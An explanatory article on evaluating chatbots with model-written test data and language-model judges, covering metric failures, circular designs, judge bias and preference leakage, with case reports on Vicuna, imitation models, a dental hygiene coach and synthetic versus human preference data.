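# Evaluating chatbots without a human-written benchmark: the risks of model-generated data and model judges

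## Why some chatbots have no human-written test, and what is used instead

A chatbot, or dialogue system, is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most chatbots today run on a large language model, a neural network that learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Before releasing a chatbot, developers usually measure the quality of its replies with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions or conversations with a rule for scoring the answers. People have written many benchmarks for common tasks in English, but none for many other uses and languages. In those cases, developers often use one language model to write the test and another, or the same one, to score the answers.

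Using models to write the test and mark the answers is cheap and quick, and it can work. But a good score may show only that the models resemble one another if the same model, or closely related models, supplied the training data, wrote the test and marked the answers, a design researchers call circular.

### Why a conversation is hard to mark

A program can check the answer to an arithmetic question because there is only one right answer. But when a passenger writes to a ferry company that she has missed the noon boat, there is no single correct reply. A decent one might offer her the next sailing, ask for her booking number, or explain the refund rules.

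Older automatic measures compare a chatbot's reply with a correct one, or something close to it. BLEU, which dialogue researchers borrowed from machine translation, counts the words and short word sequences that a system's output shares with a stored reference answer. This is tolerable in translation because two good translations of a sentence usually have many words in common. *A Review of Evaluation Techniques for Social Dialogue Systems* (2017) gives a reason why it fails in conversation: there is no gold standard, and two valid replies may share few words or none.

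*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which one speaker suggests going to see a movie. The stored answer declines and proposes something active, while the chatbot's answer accepts and mentions a new film about Turing. Both answers are good, but the chatbot's BLEU score is 0. The common version of BLEU takes a geometric mean over matches of one, two, three and four words in a row, so a reply with no matching run of four words can score zero even if many single words match. Comparing meanings instead of spellings does not solve the problem, because accepting an invitation and declining it mean different things.

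Word-matching metrics can also give a wrong answer a high score. If the stored answer is "Your refund will arrive within five days" and a bot inserts "not" after "will", seven of the bot's eight words match, but the one fact the passenger wanted is wrong. Liu and colleagues urged dialogue researchers to move away from these metrics.

Each turn in a conversation also depends on the one before. Suppose a bot has three reasonable replies at every turn, and each draws a different next message from the passenger. After five turns there are 3⁵ = 243 possible conversations, and a stored transcript records only one of them. If the bot says something new at the second turn, the passenger's stored third message may no longer make sense. *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* (Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about static collections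 of dialogue, and notes that developers therefore usually test with real people or with simulated users, which are programs (now typically language models) that play the human side.

In some conversations, how the outcome is reached matters as much as the outcome itself. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) discusses counselling, where a client's relief may build gradually in response to what the counsellor says. In a model-written dialogue, the relief may instead appear halfway through because the generating procedure put it there. A grader who checks only whether the client ends up calmer will miss the difference.

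### When nobody has written the test

The simplest case is a new task, because a service that has not opened yet has no user questions to collect. *CASTLE* (2026) deals with the same problem in search rather than chat. Its developers had to generate realistic queries without live traffic to learn from.

A specialist field may have a human-written test that does not suit the country where a chatbot will be used. HealthBench is a benchmark of health consultations for which physicians wrote marking criteria for each case. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapts 79 of these consultations for Japan, because a plain translation keeps foreign emergency numbers, drug products and insurance rules in the criteria. A chatbot that rightly told a Japanese patient to dial 119 could lose credit. Revising the existing test still involved eight licensed physicians, even though a language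 model produced the first draft of the adaptation.

Languages with little data have the same problem in general. When *TalkFa* (2026) appeared, no Farsi benchmark covered both producing and understanding dialogue. According to *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a case study of Icelandic, people in this position machine-translate an existing test or have a language model write question-and-answer pairs from sources such as Wikipedia.

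Sometimes the conversations exist but developers may not use them. *Roleplaying with Structure* (2025) cites privacy law in the United States, the European Union and China, as well as the ethics of client confidentiality, as barriers to using therapy sessions. In other cases, a human-written test takes too much money and time. According to *Health-SCORE* (2026), 262 physicians contributed to HealthBench over 11 months. Few developers of a chatbot for one clinic or company can pay for a similar effort.

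### The usual substitute

Return to the ferry company, and suppose that it sails from Estonia and wants a bot that answers passengers in Estonian. It has no archive of chats it can use. So it asks a large commercial model, the *teacher model*, to write 5,000 conversations between passengers and a helpful agent. Text of this sort is *synthetic data*. (Researchers have made it on a larger scale: *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026) describes 10,000 synthetic customer-support dialogues in each of four languages, Estonian among them.)

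The company sets aside 500 of the conversations as the test and trains a small *student model* on the other 4,500. The student costs less to run and can stay on the company's own computers. Training one model on another's outputs is called *distillation*. The company then gives the student the passengers' messages from the 500 test conversations and collects its replies. A *judge model*, which is a language model instructed to mark replies, scores them or compares them with replies from a rival, such as the bot the company uses now.

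Setting some conversations aside for testing is standard practice in machine learning because it keeps the student model from scoring well by memorising the test. But the test still isn't independent of the teacher model, which wrote both the training and test conversations, so both contain the same turns of phrase and mistakes.

In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot to coach dental hygiene students, using other models to write its data and judge its replies. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote 4,000 coaching dialogues, including the student's message and the coach's feedback. The researchers kept 200 for testing, with Claude's feedback as the reference answers, and trained two small models on the other 3,800. Five judges then marked the small models' replies: a newer Claude, related to the model that wrote the dialogues; a Qwen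 and a Granite model, each related to one of the small models; and two models unrelated to any of these. The researchers acknowledge that no dental expert had checked the training text or the reference answers. They present the project as a demonstration of a screening procedure and do not claim that its scores measure clinical quality.

### How a judge model gives its verdict

Human raters can weigh tone and context, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. Formulas like BLEU are fast but need a fixed target. A judge model can assess open-ended text against a written standard as often as needed. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents an ordinary judge as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the text under evaluation, C is everything else the developer supplies, and ŷ is the verdict. C usually holds an instruction and a criterion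 such as helpfulness. According to *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), it may also hold a definition of the criterion, worked examples, or a reference answer.

In the formula, the judge has only x and C to go on, apart from what it learned in training. If the ferry bot writes that it has moved the passenger to the 18:00 sailing, the judge can assess whether the sentence is clear and polite, but not whether the booking system now holds a seat for her. You et al. focus mainly on newer judges that can look such things up with software tools.

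In *single-response scoring*, also called pointwise scoring, the judge reads one reply and gives it a mark, perhaps from 1 to 5. In *pairwise comparison*, it reads two replies to the same message and picks the better one. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, regard single scores as simple to use but weak at showing relative differences, and pairwise comparison as better suited to subtle ones. The results of one method can't always be worked out from the other. A judge may give reply A a 5 and reply B a 4, then choose B when it sees them side by side. It may also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, in which case no set of scores could match its choices.

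Developers usually sum up pairwise verdicts as a *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which the judge picks one system's response. Suppose the ferry company's judge picks the student on 310 of the 500 test messages, picks the current bot on 160, and rates 30 as ties. The student's win rate is 62%. It is 65% if each tie counts as half a win and 66% if ties are excluded, so developers should state which rule they use. A win rate also depends on the opponent, so winning 62% of comparisons against a bad bot is only weak evidence that the student is good.

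Judges can be given a reference answer in either format. DeShong and colleagues had judges score each reply by itself, and gave them Claude's stored answer as a reference for two of the seven criteria, correctness and completeness. The judges had no reference answer for the other five, which include safety and relevance. A reference answer helps a judge with little knowledge of the subject, if the answer is correct.

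### Where the loop closes on itself

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) discusses circularity in the testing of search engines, and its comparison applies well to chatbots. BM25 is a long-established formula for ranking documents. If researchers declared BM25's own top ten documents to be the correct ones, BM25 would get a perfect score, and nobody would accept the test. The same mistake is harder to spot with language models. Dietz and colleagues warn that it can happen even when the system's developers and the evaluators work independently, and *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) names two ways it can happen, through a shared underlying model or a similar prompt. Circularity can enter at three separate points, and fixing one does not fix the others.

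A judge that is the teacher itself, or a sibling from the same developer, may reward the student for writing like the teacher. The teacher's replies open with an apology, set out the options in a numbered list and close by wishing the passenger a pleasant voyage. The student learns this pattern, along with some knowledge of ferries, from its 4,500 conversations. The company's current bot, which just tells the passenger that she is on the 18:00 boat at no charge, may therefore lose the comparison. The company cannot tell from a win rate of 62% how much came from better help and how much from the judge's preference for the teacher's style. Researchers call this inflation preference leakage.

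If the company switches to a judge from an unrelated developer, the test is still the one the teacher model wrote. Its simulated passengers give their booking numbers and raise one problem at a time, in full sentences. Real passengers write from the quay with a phone in one hand, forget the booking number, and complain about two things at once. The student model was trained on tidy messages, and the test contains more of them.

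Reference answers add a second source of error. Suppose the teacher generated the false claim that dogs travel free, the student was trained on it, and the stored answer repeats it. Even a judge that follows the stored answer exactly will then mark the student right and a chatbot with the correct answer wrong. The student would also lose a point if it gave the correct answer instead of repeating the teacher's error. Dietz and colleagues quote the search researcher Soboroff's remark that a model that writes the "truth data" for a test becomes a ceiling on performance.

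Using another model to write the test helps only if that model is unrelated to the other models in the evaluation. If the judge writes the test, it will later compare replies with its own text. If the current bot runs on a model related to the one that wrote the test, the current bot may get the unfair advantage, which would make the student look worse than it is.

Agreement between model judges is not enough to show that they are accurate. When someone at the company asks how anybody knows the judge is any good, the developers run two more commercial models over the same replies, find that all three largely agree, and look no further. But Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* that judges may agree because they recognise quality or because they share blind spots, and that agreement figures alone can't distinguish the two. All three models might rate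 long, courteous replies highly, and none of them has had access to the ferry company's policy on dogs.

There are more careful ways to check a judge without people. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) describes a protocol that damages the meaning of model-written text by controlled amounts and checks whether an evaluation measure responds. This is better than counting agreements because the experimenter knows which texts should score lower. The paper still names circularity as a concern, chiefly when the same model generates and judges the text, and accepts that a new task or language may need some human labels first. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is stricter. It argues that letting a model decide the right verdict means testing a model against itself, so it leaves that decision to human annotators.

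### Why a stable score can still be wrong

A test is *reliable* if repeating it gives the same score, and *valid* if the score measures what people say it measures. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) take this distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences. They link low reliability to random error, which makes scores vary between runs, and low validity to systematic error, which shifts scores in the same direction every time.

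The two need different remedies because averaging more runs reduces random error but not bias. A judge's score for a reply can be written as q + b + e, where q is the reply's real quality, b is a constant bias, and e is random error with an average of zero. Suppose the reply deserves 6 out of 10, the judge adds 1.5 points for the teacher's style, and e has a standard deviation of 1. A single run might give 6.8 or 8.4. If the company averages 100 independent runs, the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.1 and the result settles close to 7.5, which is still 1.5 points too high.

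Chen and colleagues turn this into a two-part test. They first make a change to a reply that should not affect the judge's verdict, such as a different greeting, and record how often the verdict stays the same (S). They then make a small change that should affect it, such as turning a refund within 14 days into one within 40, and record how often the verdict changes (R). A good judge needs a high score on both. A judge that returns the same verdict whatever it reads has S = 1 and R = 0. They compare such a judge to a thermometer stuck at one reading.

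Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues stress that validity applies to a particular interpretation of a judge's scores in a particular setting. Good results on news summaries therefore don't show that a judge can be trusted to grade answers to ferry passengers. The same score can also be valid for one purpose and not for another. If the ferry company only wants to know whether distillation worked, meaning whether the small model now answers much as the large one would, a test and a judge that both come from the large model may be quite suitable. The problem arises when the company treats the score as evidence that passengers will get the right answer.

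## Case reports of chatbots evaluated by models

Developers have published accounts of real projects similar to the ferry company's. The four described below, in order of date, differ in who or what wrote the training data, the test and the verdicts. These differences determine how much we can conclude from each result.

### Vicuna and the 90% figure

In March 2023, students and professors from Berkeley and several other universities released Vicuna-13B, a chatbot with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). The title of their announcement, LMSYS's blog post *Vicuna* (2023), claims that the bot has 90% of ChatGPT's quality. The team started from LLaMA, a Meta language model that had not been trained as an assistant. They spent about $300 training it further on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their chats with ChatGPT.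 They trained Vicuna to imitate ChatGPT's answers but not the questions people had written.

The test had 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as roleplay, coding and estimation problems. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, generated the questions and marked the answers. It scored Vicuna's answer and a rival's side by side, giving each a mark out of ten based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. The team then added up the marks. Vicuna's total was 638 against ChatGPT's 693, and the ratio of the two, about 0.92, is the source of the 90% figure.

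The ratio of two chatbots' total scores is a strange measure of quality. GPT-4 also compared Vicuna with Alpaca, an earlier chatbot from Stanford, and preferred Vicuna on more than 90% of the questions. Yet Alpaca still had 83% of Vicuna's "quality", with a total of 583 to Vicuna's 704, because GPT-4 gave Alpaca's answers an average of 7.3 out of 10. Vicuna's own total also varied with its opponent, from 638 against ChatGPT to 704 against Alpaca.

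In a note marked by an asterisk in the post's title, the team called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and asked for more rigorous work. They also warned in the post that GPT-4 was not very good at judging maths and code.

*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reported a more basic fault, that GPT-4's verdict could depend on the order in which it saw the two answers. On the same 80 questions, Vicuna beat ChatGPT 51.3% of the time when its answer came first and 23.8% of the time when it came second. Swapping the answers changed the verdict on 37 of the 80 questions, although the prompt told the judge to ignore the order. Order could decide a close contest like this one, but it had little effect when Vicuna was compared with Alpaca, which it beat 92.5% of the time in either position.

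Within weeks there were also votes from people. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. In LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023), based on 13,000 votes, Vicuna had a rating of 1083 and GPT-3.5-turbo, OpenAI's model behind ChatGPT, had 1155. The predicted share of wins for Vicuna is

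1 / (1 + 10^((1155 − 1083)/400)) ≈ 0.40,

or about two in five. LMSYS described the gap between the commercial models and the open ones as substantial.

But the votes put LLaMA, Alpaca, Vicuna and ChatGPT in the same order as GPT-4 had. So the evaluation ranked these four correctly with only 80 questions, even though its headline percentage had no clear meaning.

OpenAI's models wrote Vicuna's training answers, the test questions and the verdicts, so the design was close to fully circular. The direction of any bias is hard to determine because ChatGPT is also an OpenAI model, and Alpaca was trained on the outputs of another. A judge biased toward OpenAI's style would have helped both of them as well as Vicuna, leaving only LLaMA and Google's Bard without the advantage. The design provides no way to measure this effect.

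### Imitation models and the people who liked them

The Vicuna team followed up with a more formal study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), for which they wrote 80 new questions by hand. They used the questions to compare versions of a smaller Vicuna trained on different amounts of ShareGPT data. GPT-4 gave plain LLaMA 2.74 out of 10. Training on only 3,000 selected conversations raised the score to 5.95, and training on the full dataset, with about 77 times as much text, raised it only to 6.00. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, plain LLaMA got 35.2% right, the version trained on 3,000 conversations got 37.3%, and the version trained on the full dataset got 47.1%.

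GPT-4's marks therefore did not distinguish between two models whose exam results differed by almost ten points. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a model trained on a small set of good conversations quickly learns a style that GPT-4 rates highly, but learns little else.

Human judges can favor style too, as Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained models of several sizes to imitate ChatGPT, using up to 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, mostly from ShareGPT. They then paid 71 crowd workers to compare the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. Three workers rated each pair without knowing which answer was which. Overall, the workers rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

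"Equal or better" is a generous measure because it includes ties. If the workers had called 40% of the pairs a tie, two evenly matched chatbots would each have scored 70%. Even so, the result suggested that a small, cheap model roughly matched ChatGPT.

Tests with known answers did not confirm this. On Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA got 20% right before the imitation training and 15% after, while ChatGPT got 31%. Imitation training did not improve scores on MMLU or a coding test either.

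The imitators' answers did become more like ChatGPT's in form. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, plain LLaMA also gave a list 13% of the time. The imitator trained on the most data did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. In one example, the imitator answered a question about machine learning with the same opening overview, list and closing summary as ChatGPT, but the content was entirely wrong.

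Gudibande and colleagues argue that the crowd workers missed such errors because they lacked the expertise or time. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. It comes from other tests and from examples, and the researchers did not fact-check all 255 rated answers. The workers may also have been rewarding real improvements, because the imitators followed instructions much better than plain LLaMA and produced less toxic text.

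The researchers also had GPT-4 compare the answers, and its verdicts followed the same trends as the crowd workers'. This agreement could mean that GPT-4 was a good judge, but it could equally mean that a confident, well-organised answer impresses both. Mukherjee and colleagues' worry that judges share blind spots thus applies to people too, at least to those who do not know the subject.

Zheng and colleagues found that training on ShareGPT data raised MMLU results, and that more of it raised them further, while Gudibande and colleagues found no gain. The teams used different amounts of data and different training settings, and either difference could explain the conflicting results. The claim that imitation teaches only style is therefore too strong.

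Training a model to imitate ChatGPT on one narrow task taught it more than style. Gudibande and colleagues gave ChatGPT ten examples from Natural Questions and had it write about 6,000 similar questions with answers. After training on these, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model answered 27% of the test questions correctly, which closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between plain LLaMA and ChatGPT. This result is encouraging for a company that wants a small chatbot for one job. The evidence is sound because the test questions and answers came from people, even though a model wrote the training data, and the score didn't depend on a judge's preferences.

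### The dental hygiene coach

DeShong and colleagues, who built the coach for dental hygiene students, had no such test. Their field is short of teaching staff, and they wanted a model small enough to run on a school's own computers so that confidential information could stay there. They used Claude Sonnet 5 as the teacher model and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B as the student models. They trained each student model three times, on 1,000, 2,000 and all 3,800 of Claude's training scenarios, and collected replies to the 200 held-out scenarios from all six trained models.

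Five judges then scored these 1,200 replies on seven criteria: correctness, completeness, faithfulness to the scenario, relevance, following instructions, safety and hallucination (whether the reply contains an invented claim). They answered yes or no for hallucination and scored the other six from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Three of the judges, Qwen3.8-27B, Granite-4.2-30B and Google's Gemma-4-31B-it, ran locally. The other two, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, were commercial services.

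The purpose of the project was to find out which judge and which student deserved an expert's limited time. The screening procedure has six stages:

1. Decide what the chatbot must do, and keep only the criteria that a written marking scheme can define.
2. Audit each judge's marks for gaps, values that are not on the scale, and criteria on which every reply got the same mark.
3. Compare the local judges' marks with those of the commercial judges.
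4. Check whether any judge favours its relatives.
5. Check whether the choice of student depends on the judge or on a few faulty replies.
6. Have experts mark replies without seeing the judges' marks, and compare the results.

DeShong and colleagues carried out the first five stages and only proposed the sixth. They state that a judge could pass every stage before the last and still be inaccurate.

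#### Judges that disagreed more than the students differed

GPT-6.1 Sol gave the Granite student trained on the full 3,800 scenarios an average correctness score of 0.730, while Granite-4.2-30B gave the same 200 replies an average of 0.950. Under any single judge, the two students differed by at most 0.036. Changing the judge could therefore change the score about six times as much as changing the student.

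Three judges rated the Granite student higher on correctness and two rated the Qwen student higher, but none of these differences was large enough to rule out chance. If all the judges had favored the same student, differences in their strictness would not matter for choosing between the students.

The third stage compared how the judges ranked the replies instead of how high they scored them. It used the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if two judges put the replies in exactly the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The correlation between Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol was 0.58 on correctness and only 0.34 on safety. A local judge passed a criterion if the researchers could not detect a difference between its correlation with the commercial judges and their correlation with each other. Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma passed six of the seven criteria and Granite-4.2-30B passed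 one, so the researchers dropped Granite as a candidate.

This rule is lenient. A correlation of 0.34 is a low standard for safety. And because a judge passes when no difference is detectable, a smaller test is easier to pass, since random variation makes differences harder to detect. DeShong and colleagues acknowledge that a pass is not evidence that two judges are equivalent.

The judges disagreed widely on hallucination. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged invented claims in 39% of the Qwen student's replies, while Granite-4.2-30B flagged them in 4.5%. In 39 replies, GPT-6.1 Sol flagged something that no other judge did. These may be real errors that the other four judges missed, which an expert could check by reading the replies.

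#### Replies that ran on

The clearest findings were accidental. The researchers capped replies at 1,536 tokens, three times the typical length of Claude's feedback. The Granite student never reached the cap, but 35 of the Qwen student's replies did, 24 from the version trained on 2,000 scenarios and 11 from the version trained on 3,800. In nearly all of these replies, the student finished its feedback and then continued with repeated, unrelated or made-up text until it reached the cap.

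A reader without dental training can see that such a reply is bad. All five judges gave these replies lower marks for following instructions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the harshest, with an average of 0.271 for these replies and 0.955 for the others from the same two versions. Four judges also marked them down heavily on relevance. The exception was Granite-4.2-30B, which gave them 0.979 and the others 0.992. Its marks for correctness did not fall. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the runaway replies slightly higher marks for completeness than the others, 0.807 against 0.781.

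If the feedback at the top of a reply is accurate, a judge may reasonably rate the reply correct despite the babble underneath, but a nearly perfect mark for relevance is harder to defend. The exact numbers are rough because there were only 35 such replies, all from one student. Still, a judge that does not lower its marks for pages of unrelated text has a fault that developers can find without experts, and that average scores would have hidden.

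#### The search for family preference

Two of the local judges had a relative among the students, which let the researchers look for family preference. A judge that simply prefers its relative proves nothing, because the relative may be better. DeShong and colleagues therefore used Gemma, which is unrelated to either student, as a control. For each judge *j* they calculated

G(j) = average mark of the Qwen student − average mark of the Granite student,

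and then compared G(Qwen judge) with G(Gemma). If the Qwen judge favoured its family, its gap should be higher than Gemma's on any criterion where a high mark is good. On correctness the gaps were −0.036 and +0.015, so the Qwen judge was about 0.05 *less* favourable to its relative than Gemma was. The researchers made 14 comparisons of this kind for the two related judges. Five leaned towards family preference, and chance could explain all five.

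They needed a different method to test whether Claude Sonnet 5.5 favoured students of Claude Sonnet 5, because both students had learned from Sonnet 5. They reasoned that more training on Sonnet 5's text should increase any advantage, so the difference between Sonnet 5.5's marks and GPT-6.1 Sol's should grow as the training data increased from 1,000 to 3,800 scenarios. On correctness, the difference grew for the Qwen student, from 0.059 to 0.168, but shrank for the Granite student, from 0.200 to 0.148. The difference did not grow for both students on any criterion.

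This is only moderately reassuring about the judges related to the students. On safety, for example, the result for the Qwen judge is compatible with a family bonus of up to 0.045, while the students' safety scores differed by at most 0.024 under any judge, so a bias big enough to reverse the choice between them could have gone undetected. Gemma and Granite-4.2-30B also gave over 80% of replies full marks for correctness, which left little room to show a preference.

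The check on Claude has a deeper problem, which the researchers acknowledge. The dental project detected no preference leakage, but its design could not have detected a constant amount of it. Suppose Claude Sonnet 5.5 adds 0.05 to the score of every reply that sounds like Claude. If 1,000 scenarios are enough to teach a student model to sound like Claude, the bonus is the same at every training size and cancels out when the researchers subtract one size's score from another's. Zheng and colleagues' experience with 3,000 conversations suggests that models do pick up a teacher's style early.

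#### Marking against Claude's answers

The judges also depended on Claude more directly, because its unchecked answers served as the references for correctness and completeness, under the heading "GROUND TRUTH". For correctness, the judges were instructed to treat Claude's answer as an important reference but not to insist on the same wording or approach, and to accept a different answer if it was clinically accurate. A knowledgeable judge could therefore overrule Claude, but it is unknown whether any did.

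This makes the improvement with training harder to interpret. GPT-6.1 Sol's average mark for the Granite student's correctness rose from 0.604 with 1,000 training scenarios to 0.704 with 2,000 and 0.730 with 3,800. The student may have become a better coach, but it may also have become better at predicting what Claude would write, including Claude's errors. The completeness marks are even more vulnerable to this problem, because the judges used Claude's answer to decide which points a good reply should cover, and the student had learned from thousands of examples which points Claude usually covers.

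The design is more useful for choosing between the students than for measuring how good either is. Both learned from the same text and were judged against the same reference answers, so an advantage for sounding like Claude should help both about equally. DeShong and colleagues counted a difference as real only if several judges agreed on it, and no criterion met that requirement. The Granite student led in 29 of the 35 combinations of judge and criterion, but these results are not independent because they all come from the same few hundred replies. When the researchers left out the runaway replies, the count fell to 26.

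The researchers chose the Granite student for expert review anyway, partly because it had never produced a runaway reply. This is a good reason that doesn't depend on trusting any judge. They describe the overall choice as a tentative preference.

### Human or model-written data for the same money

The fourth case is about whether a developer with a limited budget should pay people for training data or have models make it. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, studied *preference data*, which is pairs of replies to the same message with the better one labelled. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two tasks, giving helpful replies and summarising forum posts. Each model learned first to copy the preferred replies and then to favour them over the rejected ones.

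For the synthetic data, the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT wrote both the user and assistant turns, with two versions of the final reply. Qwen-3-32B then chose the better version by majority vote, judging each pair 32 times with the order shuffled. Writing the conversations for the helpfulness task cost under $16, and the voting cost over $1,000. Each finished example cost about one cent, compared with the researchers' estimate of $1.30 for a human-labeled example.

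The test used 2,048 items per task from existing datasets with human preference labels. The judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, compared each model's reply with the one human annotators had preferred. It is unrelated to the model that wrote the synthetic data and to the one that labelled it. This design avoids the most obvious circularity in the Vicuna and dental projects.

Synthetic data was clearly better at low budgets. Models trained on it made most of their gains within the first few hundred dollars and then levelled off, while models trained on human data of the same cost often changed little. On helpfulness, human data caught up only at $13,000, where it overtook synthetic data for two of the three models. On summaries, it still trailed at that budget. Mixing the two did not help. At $13,000, the Llama model's summaries had a win rate of 52% to 56% after mixed training, compared with 59%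 for human data alone and a best result of 72% for synthetic data alone.

Human labels did not guarantee quality either. One of the human datasets takes its preferences from Reddit comment scores, and training on it made all three models worse than they were before training.

#### What 50 comparisons can validate

All these win rates depend on gpt-oss-20b's judgments. To check them, two of the researchers labelled 50 comparisons per task, using the judge's instructions. The results are below, along with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect.

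| Who agreed with whom | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| The two researchers | 80% (0.58) | 60% (0.21) |
| Judge and first researcher | 72% (0.43) | 78% (0.56) |
| Judge and second researcher | 76% (0.50) | 66% (0.30) |

Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the judge agrees with each person about as often as the people agree with each other. The table fits that conclusion, but it is weak support for the judge, mainly because the sample is small. An observed agreement of 72% in 50 comparisons is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 83%. On summaries, the two researchers agreed only 60% of the time, so matching them is not hard, and it is unclear whether the judge had a stable human verdict to match.

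The check also doesn't show whether the judge favours models trained on human data or models trained on synthetic data, which matters most because the study compares the two. If gpt-oss-20b rated text higher for sounding model-written, it would raise the win rates of the synthetic group but not the human group. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to measure the judge's errors separately for each group, and 50 comparisons are too few for that.

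A second judge, Qwen3.8-27B, evaluated far more comparisons and agreed with the first judge on 84% of those for helpfulness and 66% of those for summaries. But it belongs to the same series as the model that labelled the synthetic data, so it is not a fully independent check.

Some of the synthetic data's lead on summaries may reflect the judging rules. Models trained on synthetic data wrote shorter summaries, averaging 92 tokens compared with 213 after training on human data. Banerjee and colleagues count their models' short replies in favour of the result, since judges are known to prefer long answers. But for summaries, they told the judge to put conciseness and clean formatting ahead of accuracy and coverage, and to let a shorter, well-formatted summary beat one that was longer than the post. The two researchers followed the same rules, so their labels don't show whether ordinary readers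 would agree with them.

Still, only a very biased judge could have created the whole pattern, because the differences at low budgets are large. As with Vicuna and Alpaca, a large difference can remain despite considerable error in the judge. For models of this size, it seems fairly safe to say that synthetic data is the better buy for the first few hundred dollars. The budget at which human data catches up is much less certain, because a modest bias could move it by thousands of dollars.

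### The limits of a single case

A case report is good evidence that something can be done, for example that a small team can train a specialised chatbot on model-written text, run it on its own computers and have several judges mark every reply. A few examples in such a report are also enough to expose faults that anyone can recognise. If a judge changes its verdict when two answers swap places, or gives a rambling reply nearly full marks for relevance, it is faulty regardless of which answers are factually correct.

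Checking whether an ordinary verdict is right requires a standard from outside the set of models. For Vicuna, visitors' votes later provided one, though style may have swayed the visitors too. The dental project has not yet had its expert evaluation. The ferry company could follow the first five stages of the dental procedure and reject a faulty judge or a student model that rambles, but still not find out that its bot gives wrong answers about dogs.

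A single project also cannot show how much of a score is due to the judge and the teacher model belonging to the same family. The Vicuna and dental teams each had only one source of training answers, so they had no comparison. Measuring the effect would require training the same student on text from different teachers, having the same judges score every version, and checking whether each judge gives higher scores when the teacher is from its own model family.

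## Experiments in which the judge is related to the teacher

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment that the case reports lacked and named the bias. Preference leakage occurs when a judge related to the teacher rates the student's replies higher, on average, than an unrelated judge with the same ability to recognise quality would. The name recalls data leakage, in which test questions end up in a model's training data. In preference leakage, the student may never have seen the questions, but it has learned the judge's preferences from the teacher's text.

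Li and colleagues distinguish three ways for a teacher and a judge to be related. They may be the same model. One may have inherited from the other, which means its developers started from the other model or trained it on the other's outputs. Or they may belong to the same family, like two versions of GPT, which share much of their design and training data. Developers can usually recognise a shared family by the name, but inheritance is harder to spot because companies rarely disclose their training data.

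### Three teachers that are also the judges

The researchers took 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions, and had three models answer them: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-1.5-flash and Meta's LLaMA-3.3-70B. They trained one copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers, then did the same with Qwen-2.5-14B. Both are base models, which can continue a text but have not been trained as assistants. Models already trained as assistants may have learned from another model's text, which would have made the comparison less clear.

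This produced three Mistral students and three Qwen students. Within each group, the students differed only in their teacher. All six answered the 500 difficult questions in Arena-Hard and the 805 questions in AlpacaEval 2.0, two existing benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 reduces the effect of answer length on the result. The three teachers then acted as judges and compared the students' answers in pairs.

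To see how the researchers turned the verdicts into a score, call two of the teachers G and M, and their students by the same letters. Suppose judge G prefers student G in 60% of the comparisons, while judge M prefers it in only 45%. If there are no ties, student M gets 40% from judge G and 55% from judge M. The *preference leakage score* is

PLS = ½ × [(W_GG − A_G)/A_G + (W_MM − A_M)/A_M],

where W_GG is the win rate of student G under its own teacher, A_G is the average of student G's win rates under the two judges, and W_MM and A_M are the same quantities for student M. Here A_G is 52.5%, and judge G's figure is 7.5 points above it, which is 14.3% of the average. For student M the average is 47.5% and the excess is again 7.5 points, or 15.8%. The score is the mean of the two, about 15%.

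That is also the gap in points between the judges, 60 minus 45. Without ties, the formula reduces to d / (4a(1 − a)), where d is the gap between the judges and a is student G's average win rate. If the students are evenly matched, a is 0.5, the denominator is 1 and the score equals the gap. If they are unevenly matched, the score is larger than the gap and exaggerates the disagreement. For example, with an average win rate of 80%, the same 15-point gap gives a score of 23%.

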